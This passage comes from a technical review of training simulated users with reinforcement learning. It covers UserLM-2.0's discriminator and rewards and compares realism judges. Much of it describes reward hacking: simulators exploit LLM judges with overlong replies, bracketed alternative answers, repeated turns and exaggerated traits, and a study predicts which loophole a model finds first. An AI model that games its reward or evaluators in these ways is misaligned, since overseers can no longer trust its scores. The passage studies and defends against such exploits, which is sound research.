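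The discriminator is a version of ModernBERT, a text classification model, and has 395 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the simulator. It estimates the probability that the user is real from the user's messages and the intent. Gul and colleagues left out the assistant's messages because the assistants in the real and simulated conversations wrote differently, which let the discriminator tell the two apart every time. Without those messages, the discriminator can't check whether the user responds to what the assistant said, so a simulated user who ignores a clarifying question could score as well as one who answers it.

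They retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, pairing each simulated conversation with a real one that had the same intent. Half of the data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training. (The initial discriminator learned from the fine-tuned model's conversations.)

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the older half is useful. In the study, a small chat model learned to imitate GPT-5's answers while a discriminator learned to tell the two models' answers apart. If the small model stops making up facts and starts refusing to answer, a discriminator trained only on the latest answers will gradually lose the ability to detect made-up facts, so the small model can go back to making them up. When half of the discriminator's data came from earlier steps, its accuracy fell below chance once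 during training instead of six times, and LLM judges scored the small model's answers 1 to 2 points higher.

Old data also has a drawback, because the discriminator now compares people with a mixture of the current simulator and its predecessors. If the simulator in the earlier example used to accept 90% of offers and now accepts 60%, an equal mixture of the two accepts 75%. D for accepting is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.75) = 0.44, so the discriminator still rates acceptance as more likely to be simulated than human, even though the current simulator matches the human rate.

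### A pass mark instead of a score

UserLM-2.0's naturalness reward is 1 if the discriminator's probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This discards most of what the discriminator learned. Conversations with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.97 both get 1. If eight conversations have probabilities between 0.02 and 0.45, they all get 0, and GRPO can't favour the most natural of them.

For the best discriminator, D is above 0.5 exactly when p is greater than q. The pass mark therefore shows whether the simulator produces something too often or too rarely, but not by how much. If the simulator accepts 61% of offers, D is about 0.496 for accepting and 0.506 for changing the subject, but the rewards are 0 and 1, just as they would be if it accepted 90%. Such a reward can easily push the simulator past the right rate.

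DIAL's log-odds avoid this, as does the reward −log(1 − D) in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025). That reward rises from 0.69 when the probability D is 0.5 to 2.30 when D is 0.9. A pass mark does have the same advantage as the cap on the Turing reward, because pushing a conversation's score far above 0.5 earns the simulator no extra reward.

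### The full reward

The reward for a whole conversation is

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies the intent, repeats one of its earlier messages or starts writing the assistant's side, and this cancels the other reward terms. Otherwise, quality is 1. Coverage is the share of the intent's sub-goals that the user's messages convey, according to an LLM judge. Termination is +0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying every sub-goal, −0.2 if it ends too early, and 0 if it never ends it. The highest possible reward is 2.2.

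Suppose the intent is to plan a birthday dinner, and its four sub-goals are to ask for a menu, a shopping list, a cooking schedule and ideas for decorating the table. In one conversation, the simulator casually asks for a menu, then for a shopping list, and leaves. In a second conversation, it opens with a polished request for all four things and leaves after the assistant replies.

| | Natural, ends too early | Front-loaded, complete |
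|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Discriminator's probability | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 0 |
| Termination | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Reward | 1 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.2) = 1.3 | 1 × (1 + 0 + 0.2) = 1.2 |

The user who leaves halfway through scores slightly higher, because sounding natural counts as much as conveying the whole intent. Both users score well below the 2.2 for a conversation that is natural and complete, so training encourages the simulator to learn both qualities.

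Differences as small as 0.1 are within the coverage judge's margin of error. When Gul and colleagues tested the judge on labelled conversations, its count of sub-goals was off by 0.77 on average. With four sub-goals, that is an error of about 0.19 in the reward. This excludes the error's effect on the termination reward, which depends on the same count.

### Why the judge gets a more detailed intent

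Like UserLM-8B, the simulator receives only a general summary of the intent, while the coverage judge also receives the numbered sub-goals. The simulator therefore has to work out what, for example, someone planning a birthday dinner would ask for. If it had the sub-goals, it could get full coverage by paraphrasing them, and every conversation about that intent would look much the same.

The sub-goals must therefore be guessable from the summary. A GPT model extracted a detailed list of sub-goals from the real conversation, then rewrote it to leave out any specifics missing from the summary. In the earlier example about weight gain, if the summary didn't mention allertine, a sub-goal that named the drug would become a question about medicines in general.

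Coverage is therefore an easier test than it sounds. It measures whether the simulator raised the right kinds of request, but not whether it passed on details such as an order number or a condition like Mia Li's fallback in τ-bench. A customer-service test depends on those details. UserLM-2.0 has not been tested on such tasks, and Gul and colleagues say it is meant for ordinary chat, without tools.

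### How many conversations were usable

Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid only if it has a quality score of 1, ends with the stop marker, covers at least 80% of the sub-goals, and passes a naturalness test based on three detectors. They require all four together because separate averages can be misleading. If half of a simulator's conversations are natural but incomplete and the other half are complete but artificial, the averages for naturalness and completeness both look reasonable even though none of the conversations is usable.

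They ran each simulator four times on 2,000 intents from people who were not in the training data. In the table, USP is the simulator based on implicit profiles, and SFTUser-14B is the fine-tuned simulator from Suh and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Simulator | Quality | Coverage | Ended | Passed as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 98.9 | 85.1 | 21.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
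| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 80.4 | 79.2 | 91.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | 98.6 | 85.8 | 45.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 99.6 | 86.1 | 63.5 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 99.3 | 79.7 | 49.8 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| HumanLM-Opinion | 60.2 | 58.2 | 19.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| USP | 46.1 | 63.2 | 42.1 | 43.7 | 5.0 |
| UserLM-8B | 47.6 | 64.2 | 37.5 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B | 55.5 | 60.7 | 66.4 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
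| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 75.9 | 76.0 | 62.5 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 89.8 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real conversations | 87.9 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations more than three times as often as SFTUser-14B, the best previously released simulator. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that lead, since fine-tuning alone produced valid conversations 27.8% of the time, twice SFTUser-14B's rate. Removing one-message conversations from the training data probably helped.

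All three terms in the brackets of the reward formula mattered. Only 20.7% of conversations were valid without the naturalness reward. Without the termination reward, 18.1% were valid, and without both the coverage and termination rewards, 19.0% were, mostly because the simulator stopped ending its conversations. Coverage stayed at about 90% even without its reward. The discriminator receives the user's intent, and real users nearly always pursue theirs to the end, so it classifies incomplete conversations as artificial.

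The best prompted model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reached 6.7%. It also costs an estimated $205 per hundred valid conversations, compared with $0.11 for UserLM-2.0.

HumanLM-Opinion's result provides little evidence about HumanLM's method. HumanLM-Opinion is the only HumanLM model that Wu and colleagues have released, and they trained it to write opinions on Reddit rather than requests to an assistant. Gul and colleagues also had no profiles to give it, so they put the intent in the field for the person's interests and marked the other fields as missing.

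A fifth of the real conversations failed too. They all passed the naturalness test and counted as ended, so the failures came from the quality and coverage scores. Some real users repeat themselves, and the judges make mistakes. A perfect simulator would therefore score about 80%.

Validity also doesn't measure how hard a user is to help. Phan and colleagues, who trained MIMESIS without a discriminator, argue that a simulator should both sound natural and preserve that difficulty.

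### Longer tasks and the first message

Intents with more sub-goals give a simulator more chances to leave something out or give itself away. These are the percentages of valid conversations by number of sub-goals:

| Simulator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 35 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SFTUser-14B | 56 | 33 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 85 | 58 | 24 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
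| UserLM-2.0 | 91 | 74 | 50 | 32 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Real conversations | 88 | 90 | 76 | 68 | 82 | 79 | 82 |

The overall figure of 46.2% depends on the mix of tasks. Gul and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of intents at each length from two to six sub-goals, so a developer with longer tasks should expect far fewer valid conversations. The rise between four and five sub-goals, which also appears in the real conversations, is probably due to the 80% rule. Under that rule, a user with four sub-goals must convey all of them, but a user with five needs to convey only four.

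When given seven sub-goals, GPT-5.6-Luna covered 78% of them and UserLM-2.0 covered 79%, but none of GPT-5.6-Luna's conversations was valid. One reason is that it conveyed too many sub-goals in its first message. In conversations of up to six turns, real users conveyed 56% of their sub-goals in the first message, while the prompted GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro conveyed 70 to 77%. UserLM-2.0 revealed its intent at a pace closer to real users' and covered 90% of the sub-goals by the end of the conversation, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned model it started from.

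Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of the simulator's messages that conveyed no sub-goal from 18.6% to 4.3%, compared with 6.9% for people. However, it did not make the messages more concise. The simulator's median rose from 54 to 59 words per sub-goal, while people used 34.

### Does it still sound like a person?

A conversation passes the naturalness test if any one of three detectors gives it a score of at least 0.5. The first is a separate classifier for each simulator, trained on that simulator's conversations and real ones. The second is a single classifier trained on conversations from all the simulators. The third is Pangram 4, an existing detector trained to tell human writing from the text of AI assistants.

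This rule is lenient. If three detectors each independently missed 30% of simulated conversations, 66% would get past at least one detector. Yet a single detector that reliably spots a simulator is enough to show that the simulator differs from people, even if other detectors miss it.

The average scores, out of 100, show what the combined pass rate hides:

| Simulator | Own detector | Shared detector | Pangram |
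|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| HumanLM-Opinion | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| USP | 4.2 | 11.6 | 39.3 |
| SFTUser-14B | 10.7 | 19.0 | 32.0 |
| UserLM-8B | 12.7 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| UserLM-2.0 without coverage and termination rewards | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 |
| Real conversations | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

Against a detector trained on that simulator alone, the score fell from 25.3 before reinforcement learning to 9.4 after it. These two figures come from different classifiers, which may differ in confidence, but the average score from the shared detector, which scored both versions, also fell, from 50.7 to 36.1. Only Pangram's score rose, so the small increase in the pass rate, from 68.2% to 71.8%, must be due to Pangram.

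Pangram mostly measures whether a simulator has stopped sounding like an assistant, which isn't the same as sounding like a user. For example, the version trained without the coverage and termination rewards scored 78.8 on Pangram, close to the score of real conversations, but it scored 2.7 on its own detector, less than a third of UserLM-2.0's score.

Training against a discriminator made the simulator easier to detect. Gul and colleagues tested the discriminators from each stage of training on conversations from every other stage. The simulator learned to get past each discriminator and kept getting past the older ones, but each retrained discriminator could detect the conversations its predecessors had missed. Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator only about six times, and each new version still performed well above chance. The pass mark may have made this worse by giving the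 simulator little to learn from.

The other rewards are also partly responsible. Without the naturalness reward, the simulator scored 6.6 on its own detector and 21.0 on the shared one. Adding the discriminator therefore made the simulator more natural than the other rewards alone did, but still less natural than before reinforcement learning. This outcome isn't inevitable, because DIAL's simulator became harder for new discriminators to detect, though it was a much larger model and covered only one kind of conversation.

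The average score also limits how many conversations could pass a stricter test, in which validity depends only on UserLM-2.0's own detector. If a share s of UserLM-2.0's conversations scored at least 50, their average would be at least 50 × s. The average is 9.4, so at most 9.4/50, or about 19%, could be valid, instead of 46.2%. The equivalent limit for UserLM-2.0-SFT is about 51%, so it might have a higher share of valid conversations than UserLM-2.0.

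Gul and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the simulator much better at its task without making it less natural. The improvement at the task is well supported, since UserLM-2.0 conveys more of the intent, makes fewer basic errors and ends more conversations properly. The claim about naturalness is true only by the any-of-three rule, and no human raters took part in the test. UserLM-2.0 is the better choice for testing whether a chat assistant can handle a complete request, but the fine-tuned model it started from may be closer to real users for studying how people phrase requests.

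## How realism judges are gamed and what limits it

A judge's score for a simulated message depends partly on how realistic the message is and partly on the judge's errors. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring messages more common, whatever the reason for the score. A realistic message that the judge overrates scores higher than an equally realistic one that it rates accurately, so overrated messages gradually replace accurately rated ones. If the judge stays fixed, nothing corrects its errors, and the simulator drifts towards whatever the judge wrongly scores as realistic.

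Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" models to imitate its scores. They then trained a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

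R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence between the two), and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and is back to zero when d is about 7.4. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early.

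### What a small judge taught a simulator

Gandhi and colleagues trained two simulators on an LLM judge's scores, for comparison with their latent-reasoning method. One of the two reasoned before replying. The judge was Qwen2.5-3B, the same model the simulators started from. It compared each simulated reply with the real one and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the real reply's information.

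| Simulator | Judge's reward (out of 2) | Mean log-probability of the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | −3.56 |
| Judge-trained, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 |
| Judge-trained, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 |

The simulator with the higher reward was much worse at predicting what people said. A low log-probability for the real replies doesn't prove that a simulator's own replies are bad, because reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probability on a few replies, which could still be good. But human annotators never preferred either judge-trained simulator's reply to the real one, while the untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%.

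The simulators wrote very long replies, reaffirmed details the other speaker had just mentioned, asked needless clarifying questions, repeated recent turns word for word, and put several possible replies in brackets. The scoring rules help explain some of this. Suppose someone asks, "Are you free on Saturday?" and the real reply is "No, I'm working." A simulator that writes "Yes, I'm free (or no, I have to work)" has included the right information whichever answer the person gave. A long, rambling reply does the same less obviously, and the completeness score has no penalty for the extra material.

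Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, but the simulators then learned new exploits. The exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use as the training judge.

They had also considered rewarding style and intention, which are closer to realism than shared information is. But on 50 labelled examples, even Claude's scores for these qualities correlated with human ratings at only about 0.35, so they left both out. The judge therefore never scored whether a reply sounded human. The failure is strong evidence against this reward but weaker evidence against judges that assess realism directly.

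### Naturalness rewards that backfired

Gul and colleagues tested judges of realism by training alternative versions of UserLM-2.0 that differed only in the naturalness reward. One version used a discriminator trained once and then frozen. Two used Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. In one, it rated a conversation from 1 to 5, and in the other, it tried to pick the real conversation from a pair. A fourth version had no naturalness reward.

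| Naturalness reward | Score on own detector | Score on Pangram | Passed as natural (%) | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen discriminator | 0.8 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| LLM judge, choosing from a pair | 1.0 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| None | 6.6 | 34.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 59.2 | 71.8 | 46.2 |

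Using the frozen discriminator or either LLM judge as the naturalness reward made the simulator less natural than using no naturalness reward. Two of the three detectors used to calculate the pass rate are the same type of model as the training discriminator, which could favour UserLM-2.0. But Pangram, which another company built, ranks the five versions in the same order.

In early experiments with a frozen discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. In the final comparison, it settled on a narrow range of word and turn counts that the discriminator reliably classified as real. The discriminator had learned to separate real conversations from those of the fine-tuned starting model, presumably based partly on length. It had little basis for classifying conversations with very long user messages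 as fake because its training data contained few simulated examples of them, and retraining adds more.

The LLM judges were weak even before training. Gul and colleagues tried ten sets of prompt examples for each judge and kept the best. With those examples, the pairwise judge picked the real conversation 71% of the time, and the rating judge was off by an average of 1.2 points on the five-point scale. They conclude that LLM judges are ineffective at judging naturalness, but they tested only this one small model, and it answered without reasoning first.

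### Why Turing-RL did better with an LLM judge

Wang and colleagues trained Turing-RL with an LLM judge, and people found its replies more convincing than those of the fine-tuned model it started from, both in chat (p = 0.044) and on Reddit (p = 0.0095). The improvement carried over to conversations about bookings and other tasks that were not in the training data. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, gave Turing-RL an average of 3.86 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.27 for the fine-tuned model. A simulator that had only learned to exploit its training judge would be unlikely to improve on all these tests.

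The three studies differ in many ways at once:

| | Gandhi and colleagues | Gul and colleagues, pairwise judge | Turing-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's parameters | 3 billion | 9 billion | 397 billion |
| Role of the real text | Answer to match | Rival candidate | Rival candidate |
| Person's past messages | Not given | Not given | Given to the judge |
| Unit scored | One reply | Whole conversation | One reply |
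| Cap on the reward | No | No | Yes |
| Length control | Tried, but led to new exploits | None | Penalty |
| Starting model | Chat model | Fine-tuned on human messages | Fine-tuned on human messages |
| Training steps | 800 to 1,000 | 156 | About 100 |
| Win rate with people | 0% | Not tested | 57% (chat), 50% (Reddit) |

(The last step count follows from the size of Wang and colleagues' datasets, with 128 examples per step and three passes through the data.)

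The exploits had a weaker effect on Claude Opus 4.5, which is some evidence that larger judges are harder to game. But Gandhi and colleagues tested Claude only on exploits that had worked on a smaller judge, and a simulator trained against Claude might have found different ones.

Showing the judge a real example can't be enough on its own to prevent gaming, because Gul and colleagues' pairwise judge had one and was still gamed. Turing-RL's judge had the person's past messages as well as a real example, which makes it harder for a generic reply to pass. It also scored only one reply at a time, so the simulator couldn't increase its reward by changing the number of turns.

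Wang and colleagues capped the reward because, in preliminary runs, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. But even with the cap, a reply that scores 5 through a trick earns as much as one that scores 5 by being realistic. On chat, a version of Turing-RL that received only the person's history averaged 4.26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, where 4 means the judge can't tell the simulated reply from the real one. So despite the cap, the simulated replies seemed slightly more human than the real ones to both this judge and people.

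The length penalty is mild for long replies. In chat, a reply twice as long as the real one loses 0.2 × (2 − 1.4)/1.4, or about 0.09. Below the cap, an extra point from the judge adds 0.17, so a simulator that gains a point by doubling its length still scores higher overall. The penalty would discourage the enormous replies that Gandhi and colleagues saw, but not moderate padding.

The judge's instructions also cover particular tricks. A program lists any five-word sequences that a reply shares with the person's history or the current conversation, and the judge penalises those that aren't natural quotation. The judge also penalises replies that attack a claim nobody made, and its instructions give "the real issue is" as an example of such wording. Such specific instructions probably come from watching earlier simulators misbehave. Gandhi and colleagues' filters show that blocking known exploits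 can lead to new ones, though it may delay them long enough if training lasts only 100 steps.

Rewarding similarity to the real reply doesn't always lead to collapse. Wang and colleagues trained Sim-RL for comparison, using a judge that scored similarity much as Gandhi and colleagues' judge did, yet people chose Sim-RL's replies about half the time. This may be because its judge subtracted points for unsupported content, which lowers the score of a reply that tries to cover every possible answer, or because Sim-RL started from a model that already wrote like a person.

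No experiment separates these explanations. Wang and colleagues' ablations vary the description of the person, so they don't show how much the cap, the length penalty or the judge's size contributed. Training UserLM-2.0 with the larger judge and no other changes would test the effect of judge size, and training Turing-RL without the cap would test the cap's effect.

The two studies may also seem to disagree because they used different tests. Wang and colleagues used people and an LLM judge, while Gul and colleagues used trained detectors. A detector trained on Turing-RL's replies might spot them easily, and people might mistake the judge-trained versions of UserLM-2.0 for humans more often than the detectors did.

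### When the same judge does the training and the testing

A simulator can also exploit a judge without anyone noticing if the same judge provides the final score. An example is ProfileSim, which simulates people who receive marketing calls from Chinese financial companies. Li, Chang and colleagues (*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, 2026) fine-tuned it on transcripts of real calls and then trained it with GRPO. Each simulated customer has a personal profile and a business topic to raise.

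Part of the reward was a score for colloquial speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave this score during training and again in the test, using the same written instructions. The test also reused the training measures for matching the profile and raising the right topic. These are the results before and after reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Part of the reward? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial speech (1 to 5) | Yes | 4.46 | 4.97 |
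| Match with the assigned profile (%) | Yes | 84.29 | 92.55 |
| Raises the assigned topic (%) | Yes | 52.21 | 52.25 |
| Perplexity on real customers' replies | No | 17.52 | 17.49 |
| Characters per message | No | 11.62 | 11.14 |
| Agent's score on rare topics (1 to 5) | No | 3.56 | 3.49 |

Both large improvements are in measures the simulator trained on, while the measures outside the reward hardly changed. Li and colleagues point out that perplexity can't detect whether a customer behaves consistently over a whole call, so the flat result doesn't prove that ProfileSim exploited the judge. But it also doesn't independently support the claim that the customers became more realistic.

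The scoring instructions give credit for natural use of filler words, pauses, repetition and self-correction. In the sample conversation that Li and colleagues print, five of the customer's six replies contain the Chinese equivalent of "mm" or "er". Real people do talk like this on the phone, and one conversation is little evidence that the simulator overdoes it. Giving real customers' replies to the same judge would test this. If they averaged 4.5, the simulator's 4.97 would mean that it was exaggerating.

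Li and colleagues checked the judge against human ratings on 500 samples for each measure and found substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This makes gross errors by Gemini less likely. However, Gemini's ratings could match human ratings of how colloquial a reply sounds without matching human judgments of whether a real customer said it.

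Gul and colleagues avoided part of this problem. They used Qwen3.5-9B to judge coverage during training but GPT-5.6-Luna in the test, and the three detectors used for the naturalness score were separate from the training discriminator. They kept Qwen3.5-9B as the test judge for quality, so UserLM-2.0's improvement in quality is less certain than its improvement in coverage. UserLM-2.0 also scored slightly higher for quality than real conversations, but this doesn't mean it is more realistic, since real users sometimes repeat themselves.

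A new judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the training judge. Two models from the same developer, or two judges with the same instructions, may well overrate the same things.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

A developer can look for a judge's weaknesses before training by showing it bad outputs and counting how many it accepts. But a simulator can exploit a weakness only if it sometimes produces the output in question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November, combined the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

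exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of responses the model writes per training step, p is the share of them that follow a given pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of them and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. Training should therefore reinforce the first pattern sooner, even though the judge wrongly accepts the second at a higher rate.

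Lyu and colleagues tested this with a small model that solved maths problems and an LLM judge that compared its answers with the correct ones. They studied 14 kinds of bad answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The model wrote these on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added different amounts of each to its fine-tuning data.

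The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that most often fooled the judge came first in only six, and the pattern the model produced most often in only two. Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns in six further runs, and exposure predicted the first exploit in all six. Exposure doesn't predict which pattern the model exploits later, because one that fools the judge more often can replace the first.

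They also simulated a patch by automatically rejecting one pattern and repeating the run. In the two runs where the rejected pattern had originally appeared first, the model began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than before. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' experience with filters.

Larger or more accurate judges were not reliably harder to game. A judge with 35 billion parameters accepted "{" as a correct answer to 85% of the problems, while a specialised judge with 0.5 billion parameters accepted each of the 14 patterns at most 0.4% of the time. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one run.

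All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues explain this by the way GRPO compares responses within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

which is 2.47 if it is the only one accepted and 0.35 if seven are. A trick that works where honest attempts fail therefore gets a much stronger push. The same could happen with a simulated user. If a strict discriminator rejects seven of eight conversations, training strongly reinforces whatever got the eighth one through.

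Nobody has yet tested these predictions on a realism judge. A developer could sample conversations from the fine-tuned simulator, count how often it repeats a turn or offers two answers at once, then add each habit to other conversations and measure how much the judge's score rises. Realism is often scored on a scale, so the average rise would replace f. Length is harder to test this way because every message has some length and the simulator can increase it gradually. The method also covers only the habits the developer thinks to list.

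### Checks during training

Measures that aren't part of the reward are the most useful for spotting an exploit early. Gul and colleagues saved a copy of the simulator every 25 steps. Among the copies with good coverage, they kept the one whose distributions of message length and turn count were closest to those of real users. Comparing whole distributions matters because a simulator that always writes 40-word messages can have the same average length as people whose messages range from 3 to 200 words.

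Paying people to score every reply during training is too expensive, but they can check a few saved copies of the model. Wang and colleagues paid about $2,880 for 3,600 human judgments, or $0.80 each. Each of their training steps involved 512 replies, so having one person judge each reply would have cost about $410 per step.

| Symptom | Likely exploit | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises while the log-probability of real replies falls | Replies that fit the judge's instructions but no longer resemble human ones | Have people compare them blind with real replies, and return to an earlier copy if they do badly |
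| Messages get longer and conversations have fewer turns | The judge treats length as a sign of a real user | Compare the distributions of length and turn count with real ones, then add a length penalty |
| Conversations become very similar | One safe pattern that always passes | Sample many conversations for the same intent and measure their variety |
| Brackets, repeated turns or restated details become common | Covering several possible answers at once | Count these patterns automatically, and penalise unsupported content |
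| The simulator scores higher than real people | Exaggeration of traits that the judge associates with people | Score real messages in the same way, and cap the reward near their level |
| Scores rise with the training judge but not with others | Mistakes specific to that judge | Test with a model from another developer and different instructions |
| The simulator fools old discriminators but not new ones | Moving from one misleading clue to another | Retrain the discriminator more often, and keep older conversations in its data |
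| Only the measures in the reward improve | Learning the scoring instructions | Use human judgments and measures that played no part in training |

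## Testing whether simulated users write and behave like real ones

The easiest way to check a simulator's realism is to compare its text with people's, as Naous and colleagues do with their alignment score. The score uses ten statistics, including length, vocabulary, punctuation, the ratio of nouns to verbs, and how much each message can be compressed, which indicates how repetitive it is.

The score is 1 minus the average error, as in this invented example with three of the ten statistics:

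| Statistic | People | Simulator | Ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of words used only once | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Punctuation marks per 100 characters | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The average error is 0.27, so the score is 0.73. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, but averaging can hide a large error. A simulator that wrote messages three times as long as people's would still score 0.8 if it matched people on the other nine statistics.

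The score is good at detecting prompted simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.64 and a prompted 27B Gemma model 0.51, compared with 0.86 for the same Gemma model fine-tuned on human messages. But the statistics cover only the user's words, so the score would stay the same if a simulator's messages were shuffled and each one answered the wrong question. The score can also improve while behaviour gets worse. A 4B simulator trained without intents scored 0.80, compared with 0.76 for one trained with them, but it matched real users less closely in when it criticised the assistant (an F1 of 58.5 compared with 69.3).

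Perplexity measures how well a simulator predicts the words people wrote, given the conversation so far. That conversation is always a real one, so perplexity can't show whether the simulator drifts off course when the history includes its own messages. Calculating perplexity also requires the model's word probabilities, and Naous and colleagues report no perplexity for Gemini. Two models' figures are comparable only if both divide text into tokens in the same way.

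### Putting simulators into recorded conversations

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested simulators on 795 conversations from four public collections. ChatbotArena and OASST1 contain general chats, while ClariQ and QULAC contain searches in which the system asks clarifying questions. For each conversation, a language model described the real user's goal, tone and persona in a few sentences, and a simulator then played that user. GPT-4o played the assistant, using a copy of the real conversation to follow its course, so that the simulator faced much the same situation as the real user had.

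They measure vocabulary in three ways. One is the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, averaged over the text. This avoids a problem with simpler counts, which make long texts look less varied because words inevitably recur. Another is Yule's K, a measure of repetition:

K = 10,000 × (Σ i²Vᵢ − N) / N²

where N is the number of words and Vᵢ is the number of different words that occur exactly i times. In "black shoes not red shoes", one word occurs twice and three occur once, so K is 10,000 × (4 + 3 − 5) / 25 = 800. Five different words would give 0. The third measure is the share of different words to expect in a random sample of 42. Hathidara and colleagues express each result as the number of standard deviations from the human average, so 0 is the best score.

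They also use an LLM judge, usually Claude 4 Sonnet, in three ways. It rates how similar the simulated user is to the real one from 0 to 1. It picks the more human user from a real and a simulated conversation, with a tie counting as half a win. And it decides, from written criteria alone, whether the simulated user seems real. These measures can disagree about which simulator is better:

| Simulator | Similarity, ChatbotArena | Win rate, ChatbotArena | Similarity, ClariQ | Win rate, ClariQ |
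|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.554 | 0.499 | 0.228 | 0.419 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.446 | 0.652 | 0.213 | 0.620 |

GPT-4o more closely matched the particular person it was simulating, but Claude won more comparisons with real people. Claude judged its own messages in these comparisons. As with Turing-RL's chat replies, a win rate above 0.5 means only that the judge rated the simulated messages as more convincing than the real ones.

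A second experiment shows that a simulator can win these comparisons without being faithful to the real user. Hathidara and colleagues replaced the description of the user with a topic of a few words. On ClariQ, Claude's win rate rose from 0.620 to 0.838, while its similarity to the real user fell from 0.213 to 0.189. In an example with GPT-4o, the real user said that Mark was faster than Mary and Mary was faster than Joe, and asked whether Joe was faster than Mark. Given only the topic, the simulator asked a plausible but different question, "Who is faster, Usain Bolt or a cheetah?"

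The scores also depend heavily on the judge. For the GPT-4o simulator, average similarity ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across judges and was highest when GPT-4o was the judge. To check for bias, Hathidara and colleagues have the judge compare a conversation with itself, which should give a similarity near 1 and a win rate near 0.5. This can expose an erratic judge, but not one that gives higher scores to writing like its own. Claude's judgments agreed moderately well with those of human annotators, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 for similarity and 0.53 to 0.67 for the paired comparison.

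Simulators that seemed human to a judge could still differ from people in vocabulary. On QULAC, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well as real users on the written criteria, but all the general-purpose models used a less varied vocabulary than people. On ClariQ, Claude and GPT-5 used a vocabulary more varied than people's. Variety was also measured one conversation at a time, so a simulator that wrote the same varied messages in every conversation could get a perfect score.

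### A good recommender and a bad one

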